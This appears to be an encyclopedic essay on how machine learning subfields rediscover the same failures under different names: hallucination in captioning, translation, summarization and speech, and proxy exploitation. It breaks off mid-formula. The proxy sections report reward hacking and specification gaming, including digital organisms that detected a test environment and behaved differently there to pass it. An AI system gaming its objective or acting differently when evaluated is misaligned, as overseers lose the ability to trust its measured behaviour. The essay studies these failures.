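# Rediscovery of the same failures under different names in machine learning

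## What counts as the same failure

A captioning system describes a photograph of a plate on a table and mentions a fork that is not in the photograph. A summarizer condenses an article about a factory closure and puts the job losses at 400, a figure that appears nowhere in the article. Image researchers call the first error object hallucination, and summarization researchers have usually called the second unfaithfulness. Both systems have produced *unsupported output*, meaning output with content that the input or reference does not support.

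These may be the same failure, depending on what has to match. Suppose the captioning system mentions forks because plates and forks appear together in its training captions, while the summarizer invents figures because journalists wrote its example summaries partly from their own notes. Then a repair for the forks might do nothing for the figures, and the two groups would have lost little by working apart. If the faults have the same cause, though, each group may have spent years on work that the other had finished. Below, *rediscovery* means describing a failure that another community had already described, without drawing on the earlier work. Knowingly borrowing an idea and renaming it does not count.

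### The subfields and some basic ideas

A *subfield* is a research community with its own venues, tasks, measures and vocabulary. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which covers summarization and machine translation, publish mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Computer vision researchers have CVPR and ICCV, speech researchers have Interspeech and ICASSP, and software engineering researchers have ICSE. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, publish mainly at the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm, also use those conferences but put much of their work into preprints, company reports and web forums. Many researchers publish in more than one of these places, but a reviewer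 for a speech conference has no particular reason to know the terms software engineers use for an error.

Nearly all the failures at issue involve a model that engineers fit to data by adjusting numerical parameters until some score improves. That score is the *training objective*. In *conditional generation* the model produces an output $y$ from an input $x$, such as a caption from a picture or a summary from an article. The usual objective for a captioning model is

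$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of a caption that a person wrote, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. The sum goes up when the model gives more probability to the words that people chose. No term in it checks whether an object in the caption appears in the picture. If people who photograph plates usually mention forks, a model can score well by giving "fork" a high probability whenever there is a plate.

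The objective is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward functions, software test suites and automatic translation scores are also proxies. *Proxy exploitation* means scoring high on a proxy without producing the intended result.

Conditions can also change between training and use. A classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them does well on boats at sea but fails on a boat on a trailer. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of change, including *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation between input and correct answer, $p(y \mid x)$, does not.

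### Four senses of sameness

Two failures share a **symptom** when one description fits what an observer sees in both, as it does for the fork and the figure. A researcher could test this more carefully by giving annotators both kinds of output with the same instructions and measuring whether they agree on what to mark. The instructions would have to specify what to check the output against, because *faithfulness* is agreement with the input and *factuality* is agreement with the world. If the fork was on the table but just outside the frame, the caption is factual but unfaithful to the picture. Two papers that both count "hallucinations" may therefore be counting different things.

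The weakest claim is that two failures share a symptom, partly because any two failures do if the symptom is described loosely enough. "The system did something nobody wanted" fits every failure in machine learning. A shared symptom also supports few conclusions. Nobody can work out why two outputs contain unsupported content, or how to remove it, just from knowing that they both do.

Two failures share a **mathematical structure** when the same formal relation holds in both after a change of variables. For example, a translation system might generate a hundred candidates and keep the one with the best automatic score, while a simulated robot's training might settle on whatever behavior earns the most reward. In both cases the procedure selects the candidate $\hat{y}$ with the highest proxy value $U$, but people care about some other quantity $V$. The loss is $V(y^*) - V(\hat{y})$, where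 $y^*$ is the candidate people would have valued most. Showing that two failures share a structure requires a derivation and a check that its assumptions hold for both. A theorem about robots that assumes the error $U - V$ is statistically independent of $V$ would apply to translation only if the independence also holds, at least roughly, for translation scores. A shared structure does not explain why the proxy and the goal differ.

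Showing that two failures share a **cause** requires an intervention. Suppose both models learned from human-written texts containing details absent from the input, such as captions that name objects outside the frame and summaries with figures from a reporter's notebook. An experimenter could remove those details from both training sets, change nothing else, and retrain. If invented forks and invented figures both become rarer, the stray details were a cause of both. If only the figures become rarer, the symptom had at least two causes. A correlation between invented forks and invented figures across models would be much weaker evidence, since a better model tends to make fewer errors of every kind.

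The remaining sense is a shared **remedy**. The natural test is a transfer experiment, which applies a method that works on one failure to the other, with as little change as possible, and compares the result with the best method already in use there. A candidate would be a rule that penalizes any word to which the model gives nearly the same probability with and without the input, because such a word depends little on the picture or the article. If the rule reduced both kinds of error, it would be useful, but it would not show that they share a cause, since one remedy can work on failures with different causes. Better training data, for example, helps with almost everything. Nor does a common cause guarantee a common remedy, since an editor can delete a stray figure from a summary more easily than an annotator can redraw the boundaries in a photograph.

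These claims can come apart in any combination, so evidence for one of them is at best a hint about the others.

### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning existed, and they named two ways of getting it wrong. In 1904, Edward Thorndike gave the example of "college student", which people treat as a single concept because the phrase sounds the same each time, although it covers part-time and full-time students, extension students and residents, freshmen and graduates. He credited a Professor Aikins with calling this the *jingle fallacy*, the mistake of taking two things to be the same because they share a name. Kelley (1927) repeated the example in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* and coined *jangle fallacy* for the reverse mistake, taking two things to be different because they have different names.

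Kelley objected to comparing a pupil's "achievement" with the same pupil's "intelligence", because he estimated that at least 90 percent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same. He accepted that some pupils probably did differ in the two traits, and that the best tests could occasionally identify them. But the remaining tenth was too small for the tests of the day to measure reliably, and he called sorting a whole school grade by it "a sheer absurdity". His argument treats sameness as a matter of degree and implies that anyone who insists on two names should be able to measure the difference between them. It concerns only the overlap between measurements, and does not show that achievement and intelligence have the same causes.

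In a 1995 passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020), the psychologist J. Block wrote that the jingle mistake suggests agreements that do not exist, and that the jangle mistake creates useless redundancy, sometimes because people do not know the history of their subject.

Machine learning has well-documented jingles, in which one term is used for different things. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of "deconvolution", which originally meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution and now often refers to a different operation in neural networks. Another example is "covariate shift". An influential paper on a training technique called batch normalization used the term for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, dropping the condition that $p(y \mid x)$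 stays fixed, and by 2018 that paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term. "Generalization" can mean success on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, on a different population, or outside the laboratory. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that conflating these meanings makes systems look more capable than they are. A reader who searches for a failure by name can therefore collect papers about several different failures.

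A recent case from psychology shows how hard jangle is to diagnose. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) compares nine pairs of terms for two kinds of human thinking, among them "System 1" and "System 2", "automatic" and "controlled", and "heuristic" and "analytic". It uses a reading of the literature, a thought experiment and a language model that scored the similarity of definitions, and concludes that the terms describe very similar things. This is plausible for the modern pairs. But the list also includes Kant's distinction between knowledge from experience and knowledge prior to it, which concerns the grounds of knowledge and has little to do with fast and slow thinking. The definitions given to the language model were also paraphrased, and similar definitions are evidence that researchers describe things alike, not that the things are the same. Merging names on that basis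 risks creating a jingle, in which one name covers different things.

Measurement theory offers a stricter test. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (*convergent validity*) and stay distinct from measures of other things (*discriminant validity*). In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this test to NLP, where researchers often compute the distance between two texts in a model's internal numerical space and call it "novelty" or "creativity". They call this practice "measurement by renaming", and in a review of work from 2021 to 2025 they found nearly identical instruments used for distinct and sometimes contradictory concepts. The same test could be applied to failures. There is a decent case for one underlying tendency if scores for invented objects and scores for invented figures rise and fall together across systems that do both tasks, and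 neither merely tracks output length or the system's general quality. Otherwise, the common name may cover more than one kind of failure.

### Multiples, races and renamed rediscoveries

Repeated discovery is common in science. The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing *multiples*, and argued in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) counted as multiples both near-simultaneous discoveries and those where a scientist unknowingly repeats what someone else found years before. He noted that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple, since writers had been rediscovering it for centuries without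 developing it.

His explanation was that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Something like this happened in machine learning in the mid-2010s, when researchers in translation, captioning and summarization adopted closely related neural networks within a few years of each other. If the same tools brought the same faults, we would expect each group to run into them at about the same time, even if no one was careless.

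The phrase "in principle" makes the 1961 thesis hard to refute, and attempts to test it depend on what counts as the same discovery. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same older work as multiples. Such groups were common, which they read as support for Merton, although the group sizes had a long tail that does not fit the Poisson distribution in Merton's own model. Their criterion is generous because it treats two papers as equivalent if they supersede the same source on the same topic, and papers with a common source are not fully independent. It also cannot pair papers from communities that cite entirely different literatures, which matters a good deal for renamed failures. In *How common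 is independent discovery?*, Clancy reports 10,927 pairs of "twin" papers from the work of the researcher Bikard. These have a related limit, since Bikard found them by looking for papers that later authors cite side by side.

Merton's best-known examples are races. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, discusses the race for the structure of DNA and Newton's long campaign against Leibniz over the calculus. He and Elinor Barber studied a sample of 264 multiples and found strenuous priority disputes in 92 percent of those from before 1700 and 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Scientists in a race agree beforehand on what would count as winning and usually know who their rivals are. When they quarrel, they leave a record that identifies both discoveries.

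Rediscovery under a new name leaves no record of a priority dispute, because nobody has noticed the match. A list of multiple discoveries built from known cases will therefore miss it. A later historian has to argue from scratch that the failures are the same, often across tasks and measures that look nothing alike. Merton recognized that a finding can get lost in the noise of the scientific literature and have to be published again. He thought such repetition could be useful, since the second discovery confirms the first and gives the finding another chance to be noticed. But when the names differ, the second discovery confirms the first only once someone connects the two.

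### The failures and their names

The table lists some of the names that different communities have used for four families of failure. Each date applies to the name, and researchers may have described the behavior earlier in other words. Failures in the same family have at least roughly similar symptoms, but the grouping doesn't imply any other similarity.

| Family | Community | Name | Earliest date found |
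|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported output | Summarization | Unfaithfulness | 2017 |
| | Machine translation | Hallucination | 2018 |
| | Image captioning | Object hallucination | 2018 |
| | Speech recognition | Hallucination | 2022 |
| Proxy exploitation | Economics | Goodhart's law | 1975 |
| | Software engineering | Patch overfitting | 2015 |
| | Reinforcement learning and AI safety | Reward hacking | 2016 |
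| | Reinforcement learning and AI safety | Specification gaming | 2018 |
| | Machine translation | Metric bias | 2024 |
| Shortcut learning | Computer vision | Dataset bias | 2011 |
| | NLP | Annotation artifacts | 2018 |
| | Imitation learning | Causal confusion | 2019 |
| | Reinforcement learning and AI safety | Goal misgeneralization | 2022 |
| Errors on deliberately altered inputs | Spam filtering | Adversarial classification | 2004 |
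| | Computer security | Evasion attack | 2013 |
| | Computer vision | Adversarial example | 2013 |
| | Language models | Prompt injection | 2022 |

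## Case histories: output that the input does not support

"Hallucination" was first used in machine learning as the name of a useful technique. Researchers in several subfields then each began using it for an error, and by the early 2020s it had become the most common name for unsupported output. Readers can use the dates and reference lists in these researchers' papers to check, at least roughly, who drew on whom.

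### Invention on purpose

Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, set out to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their algorithm produced a 96 by 128 pixel image from a few slightly shifted images of 12 by 16 pixels. The small images contain almost no evidence about the shape of an eyebrow, so the algorithm supplied eyebrows based on photographs of other people. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote, repeating a sentence from Baker and Kanade (1999), a technical report with the same title.

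The method looked for the enlarged image $G_0$ that minimized

$$-\ln \Pr[G_k \mid G_0] - \ln \Pr[G_0],$$

where $G_k$ is the small image from the camera. The first term is large when $G_0$, shrunk back down, fails to match the camera's image. The second is large when the detail in $G_0$ is unlike the detail that the training faces predict. The input therefore has a term of its own, which the usual captioning objective lacks.

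To test the method, Baker and Kanade shrank photographs of 100 people, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals. With about 5,000 training images, the algorithm nearly always beat ordinary interpolation. On a set of mostly outdoor scenes it did worse than interpolation, presumably because detail learned from faces doesn't belong there. Comparing the output with the original photograph tests factuality, so invented detail was welcome as long as it was right. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they also applied the idea to printed text and called it a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm".

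Translation researchers also used the word favourably. In *Hallucinating Phrase Translations for Low Resource MT*, Irvine and Callison-Burch (2014) assumed that only 2,000 Spanish–English sentence pairs were available for training, and made up for the shortage by combining translations of single words into new phrases. This gave about 8,000 English candidates for each two-word Spanish phrase. Most were wrong, so they used a second model to discard the worst, and the remainder improved the translations. The word was still used favourably in translation in 2022, when a system named VALHALLA "hallucinated" a rough visual representation of the source sentence to help translate it.

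### The summer of 2017

Two papers published about a month apart, one on translation and one on writing reports from tables of data, used "hallucination" as the name of an error.

In June 2017, Koehn and Knowles compared neural translation systems with the older statistical kind in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained systems of both kinds on five types of German–English text, including law, medicine and film subtitles, and tested each on all five. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Of the systems trained on medical text, the neural one scored 39.4 on medical text and 3.9 on legal text, while the statistical one scored 43.5 and 10.2.

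The bad neural translations were also hard to spot. For "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the neural system trained on the Koran gave "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong. Koehn and Knowles warned that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text. They used the phrase once, without a definition or a citation. Translation researchers already had terms for describing the problem, *adequacy* (how much of the source's meaning survives) and *fluency* (how natural the result sounds). Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural systems working outside their domain gave up adequacy for fluency.

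In July 2017, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush released about 4,900 basketball reports paired with the statistics of each game, and trained neural models to write the reports (*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*). In one generated report, the visiting Houston Rockets lose in Salt Lake City, but a few sentences later they secure the victory "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman et al. wrote that the model "hallucinates factual statements", but more often called the problem a lack of "fidelity".

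Their main contribution was a way to count such errors automatically. A separate model extracts pairs such as "Favors, 15 points" from the report, and a program looks each pair up in the statistics. In the first neural model's reports, 47 percent of the extracted pairs were correct, against 71 percent for the best neural model and 92 percent for the human reports. A crude fill-in-the-blanks template reached 99 percent, but its BLEU score was 6.9, against 14.5 for the best neural model. These figures need some caution because *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports a bug in the code for the automatic measures. It also reports a bug in the dataset, which Wiseman and colleagues had already corrected. The measure covers only names paired with values, so it would probably miss the mention of the home crowd.

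Neither paper cites the other or the work on faces. Koehn and Knowles cite a 2013 paper by Irvine and Callison-Burch but not the one from 2014 with "hallucinating" in its title. Both groups cite the same neural architecture, an encoder and decoder joined by attention, which had been applied to both tasks within the previous few years. This looks like one of Merton's multiples, probably because the groups shared tools. But it's weak evidence that they worked in isolation, since they published in neighbouring NLP venues and "hallucinate" is an ordinary English word that two people could easily choose separately or pick up in conversation.

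### Unstable translations and invented forks

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited under Katherine Lee's name), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues defined hallucinations as translations "completely untethered from the source material". To produce them, they inserted one extra word into a sentence that the system translated well, then translated it again. If the score fell sharply, the new output counted as a hallucination. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reused this method, requiring the original translation to score at least 20 BLEU and the translation of the altered sentence to score no more than 3.

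A summary on Phanxuan Phuc's blog gives a rate of about 15 percent for a small version of the Transformer, now the standard architecture. That rate measures how often the alterations succeeded, so it is little guide to ordinary use. The recipe also misses some outputs that fit the definition. "Take heed of your own souls" has almost no connection to its source, but it would not count because the system never translated that sentence well. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) therefore separates hallucinations under perturbation from "natural" ones. It adds that both differ from hallucinations in summarization, partly because they are much rarer on clean input.

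In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted objects that machine-generated captions mention but the photographs do not contain. They used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined 80 kinds of object, and called their measure CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program maps words such as "player" to categories such as "person", then counts an object as absent if its category appears in neither the outlines nor the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It needs both sources because the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables", and the human captions leave a lot out. On the standard test set, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of the generated captions named at least one absent object, depending on the model.

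Rohrbach and colleagues then looked for causes, which few of the early papers did. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top guess for the last word was "fork". When they removed components from one captioning system in stages, the versions that hallucinated more made errors more like the language model's. This correlation across five versions of a single system makes over-reliance on word patterns a plausible cause, but a causal claim would need an intervention.

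The evidence from translation is mixed. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* measured how much the source sentence contributed to the output, and found that a bilingual system (one that handles a single pair of languages) largely ignored the source when it hallucinated. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that how the source contributed was a better warning sign than how much. During hallucinations, most of the source's contribution came from a few words, and these stayed the same from one output word to the next. "The model ignores its input" is therefore only roughly right for translation. Rohrbach and colleagues' test could not tell the two patterns apart because it compares only outputs.

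### Summaries, and the journalists who wrote them

Summarization researchers had mostly written about "faithfulness", as in the title of a 2017 paper by Cao and colleagues, *Faithful to the Original*. Others used "correctness" and "factual consistency". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues connected these terms to "hallucination", which they defined as any span of a summary that the article does not support.

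They distinguished two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when he was still a candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from elsewhere. Another summary, for example, renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". Three trained annotators marked both kinds in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. These included summaries of every article by each of four systems, as well as summaries written by BBC journalists, which served as the models' training examples.

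| Writer | Summaries with an intrinsic error | With an extrinsic error | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems (range) | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' row shows that, by this definition, they "hallucinate" about as often as the machines, because their sentences introduce the articles and often contain facts that the articles never repeat. A model that learns to imitate them therefore learns to add information that the article does not contain. Over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false, however, while the journalists' were presumed to be true. Training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the systems also made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists did.

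One system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. They also kept something of the older, favourable sense of "hallucinate", writing that open-ended tasks such as story generation require a model to "hallucinate text".

### Speech that nobody spoke

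In speech recognition, the error attracted wide attention through Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. Of these, 38 percent were explicitly harmful, for example by adding violence or implying a false authority.

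*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that Koenecke and colleagues saw higher hallucination rates in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity. People with aphasia often pause for a long time, so these errors may affect them more. The early work on captions, translations and summaries measured how often systems invent things, but not who is affected.

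Speech recognition also allows an unusually clear test, because the correct transcript of a recording that contains only music or traffic is empty. Barański and colleagues (2025) used such recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* and collected the most frequent hallucinated phrases into a "Bag of Hallucinations", which a program can use to find and delete those phrases in transcripts. Many were stock phrases of the kind found in subtitles.

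Subfields also classify repetition differently. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) divide natural hallucinations into "detached" output and "oscillatory" output, which repeats itself. Speech researchers call repetition "looping", and Barański and colleagues list it alongside hallucination. In summarization, Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark repetition separately, and it had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.064). Anyone who pools hallucination rates across these tasks therefore faces both the jangle fallacy, because repetition has two names, and the jingle fallacy, because "hallucination" includes repetition in translation but not in summarization.

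### Who drew on whom

Rohrbach and colleagues' paper is the clearest candidate for a rediscovery. It cites work on captioning, image recognition and evaluation measures, but no earlier hallucination papers from translation or data-to-text generation, and none on faces from the authors' own field. Yet it appeared at EMNLP, the NLP conference that had published Wiseman and colleagues a year before. The abstract puts "hallucinating" in quotation marks, as if the term were not yet established. Nothing in the paper draws on the earlier hallucination work, though the missing citations do not prove that the authors had never heard of it.

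Researchers within text generation had more contact with each other's work. Maynez and colleagues knowingly borrowed the point that training texts often diverge from their sources, citing Wiseman and colleagues for it. But they cite none of the captioning or translation papers on hallucination, nor do they cite Cao and colleagues, who worked in their own subfield.

Researchers in data-to-text generation had meanwhile adopted a remedy from translation before the two fields shared a name for the problem. Tu and colleagues had trained translation systems so that the source sentence could be rebuilt from the system's internal states. Wiseman and colleagues adapted this method to generating text from basketball statistics, and in one setting the share of correct pairs rose from 47 to 62 percent. Two years later, *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) cited a translation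 paper by Tu and colleagues for the observation that neural systems produce "fluent but inadequate" text. Other work on the same task used a different name, as in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020).

Papers soon began to connect these literatures. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) has both "faithful" and "object hallucination" in its full title. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applied the intrinsic and extrinsic categories to captions, explicitly following the text tasks. By 2023, the translation paper on model introspection cited work on basketball reports, translation and summarization together for the word "hallucinating". Speech researchers adopted the word later, aware of how it was already used. Barański and colleagues note that people mostly apply it to falsehoods from language models.

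### The measures side by side

CHAIR comes in two forms. The per-object form is

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{objects named but absent}}{\text{all objects named}}.$$

A caption that names a plate, broccoli, a table, a person and a nonexistent fork scores 1/5, or 0.2. Summarization researchers often use a claim-level score, which divides unsupported claims by all claims, so a summary that makes five claims about a factory closure and invents one of them, the number of job losses, also scores 0.2. A basketball report with one wrong pair in five gets the same score if we subtract Wiseman and colleagues' precision from one. The measures' shared mathematical structure is thin evidence of a shared failure, because "one minus precision" fits any task in which a system lists items and some are wrong.

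The two studies check output against different references. CHAIR accepts any object that a human caption mentions, so the human captions score zero by construction. Maynez and colleagues checked summaries against the article alone, and 76.9 percent of the human ones failed. If they had also accepted whatever the journalist wrote, as Rohrbach and colleagues did with captions, the human summaries would have scored zero too. CHAIR also misses most intrinsic errors. If a dog is chasing a cat, a caption that says the cat is chasing the dog still gets a perfect score, because both animals are present.

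The other form, CHAIR$_s$, is the share of captions that name at least one object absent from the image, and it depends heavily on caption length. Suppose each named object has a 5 percent chance of being absent, independently of the rest. A caption that names three objects then has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14 percent, chance of containing an error, and one that names twenty has a 64 percent chance, even though the model is equally reliable per object.

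Speech recognition has relied on the *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference transcript}}.$$

Suppose a speaker says twenty words. One speech recognizer substitutes wrong words for five of them, so its word error rate is 5/20, or 25 percent. Another transcribes all twenty correctly but adds "and he had a knife", and these five insertions also give a rate of 25 percent. The first transcript may confuse a reader, but the second may lead a reader to call the police over something the speaker never said.

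Reporting insertions separately would help in this example, but not when invented words replace real ones, because the formula then counts them as substitutions. Averaging over clips also hides the problem. If every clip has twenty words and one clip in a hundred gains an invented ten-word sentence, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. The rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because the denominator is zero.

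Other subfields had already found, each separately, that a text's resemblance to a human-written one is a poor measure of whether its details are right. The basketball template had the most accurate facts and the worst BLEU score. In captioning, Rohrbach and colleagues found that training one model directly on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. In summarization, the usual overlap score, ROUGE, had a correlation of at most 0.2 with faithfulness, while an automatic test of whether the article implies the summary reached 0.43.

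### The word in 2025 and 2026

With chatbots, "hallucination" came to mean a false statement. A person who asks a chatbot for a scientist's birthday supplies no source document, so the answer is checked against facts about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the word for plausible false statements and argues that most benchmarks encourage them, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. In Maynez and colleagues' terms, this usage concerns factuality. Under it, the correct "2016" in the election summary would no longer be a hallucination.

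Researchers still use CHAIR for vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as describing them, but they apply it to much longer texts. The captions in 2018 averaged about nine words, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts models for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so CHAIR$_s$ figures from the two periods are not comparable. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds the share of real objects that a description mentions, because a model can lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer things. Rohrbach and colleagues had suggested looking at missed objects in 2018, and Maynez and colleagues had seen a similar loophole in summarization, where copying the article's first sentence guarantees a faithful summary. The 2025 paper also expands the acronym differently, as "Captions with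 Hallucinated and Accurate Image Reporting".

Researchers have since applied the term "object hallucination" to audio. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on reducing object hallucination in audio-language models, where the "object" is something the model reports hearing that is not in the audio.

Speech recognition systems sometimes produce text for recordings without speech, and the many measurements of how often this happens vary widely. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3 percent of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88 percent for the same model. Both groups checked the output against an empty transcript, so the difference probably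 comes from the choice of sounds, their length or the settings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four newer systems wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of the noise recordings in its own test set, while the system it proposes did so for 4.5 percent.

Repairs work fairly well on this narrow version of the problem. Aparin and colleagues cut their 86.88 percent rate to 27.33 percent by adjusting Whisper's internal activity while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80 percent with no loss. Neither result shows that the repairs would reduce the invented sentences that *Careless Whisper* found in recordings of people talking.

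One finding about hallucination in machine translation evidently does not necessarily carry over to speech recognition. Raunak and colleagues found that hallucinations increase when one translation system is trained on another's output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* raises the same concern about speech recognition, because developers train smaller recognizers on Whisper's transcripts. But *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that one of these, Distil-Whisper, is less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings.

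Agents are language models that take actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms. They again raise the question of what a model's output should be checked against. MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 test of hallucination in agents, counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the record of what the agent has already done, or to what the agent can currently observe. An agent that tries to click a button missing from the page makes an error much like that of the captioning system that reported a fork, except that the agent also acts on its error.

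## Case histories: high scores without the intended result

Rohrbach and colleagues trained a captioning model directly on CIDEr, and its score rose while more of its captions named objects that were not in the image. This is also a case of proxy exploitation. Researchers in evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning, text generation, program repair and AI safety have described similar cases, with each field mostly using its own term for them.

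Writers on economics and management had made the general point by the mid-1970s. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collected examples, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. In Campbell's and Kerr's cases, people know the measure and change their behavior to suit it. A program that only keeps whatever scores highest has no such knowledge. The cases below therefore have the same symptom, and perhaps the same mathematical structure, but not obviously the same cause.

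### Creatures that did not jump

In evolutionary computation, a program scores a population of candidate designs with a *fitness function*, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 of the surprising results that researchers in the field submitted. One group concerns "misspecified fitness functions". In work published in 1994, for example, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to walk and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The highest scorers were tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking.

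Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah switched to measuring the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest, because a tower gains nothing from its height if its base stays on the ground. Some scores then rose almost tenfold. When he watched the simulation, he saw a creature made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. This raised the block that had started lowest far above the ground without a jump.

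Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms become robust to mutation, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the main environment. Organisms then evolved to perform speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, so many passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

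These stories show that a repaired measure can have a second gap, but not how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them for being surprising. They say that a mismatch between the intended and actual target is probably the most common surprise in their field. Most of the stories had circulated only by word of mouth because researchers saw them as failed experiments rather than findings, so someone in another field with the same problem would have had little to cite.

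One story in the group also fits another family of failures, which many vision researchers would call shortcut learning. Researchers wanted neural networks to learn which items were food and which were poison, but they always presented the two alternately. The best networks ignored the items and reversed their last response.

### Circling for points

Reinforcement learning had an early case in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add such encouragement safely. Suppose the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

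$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

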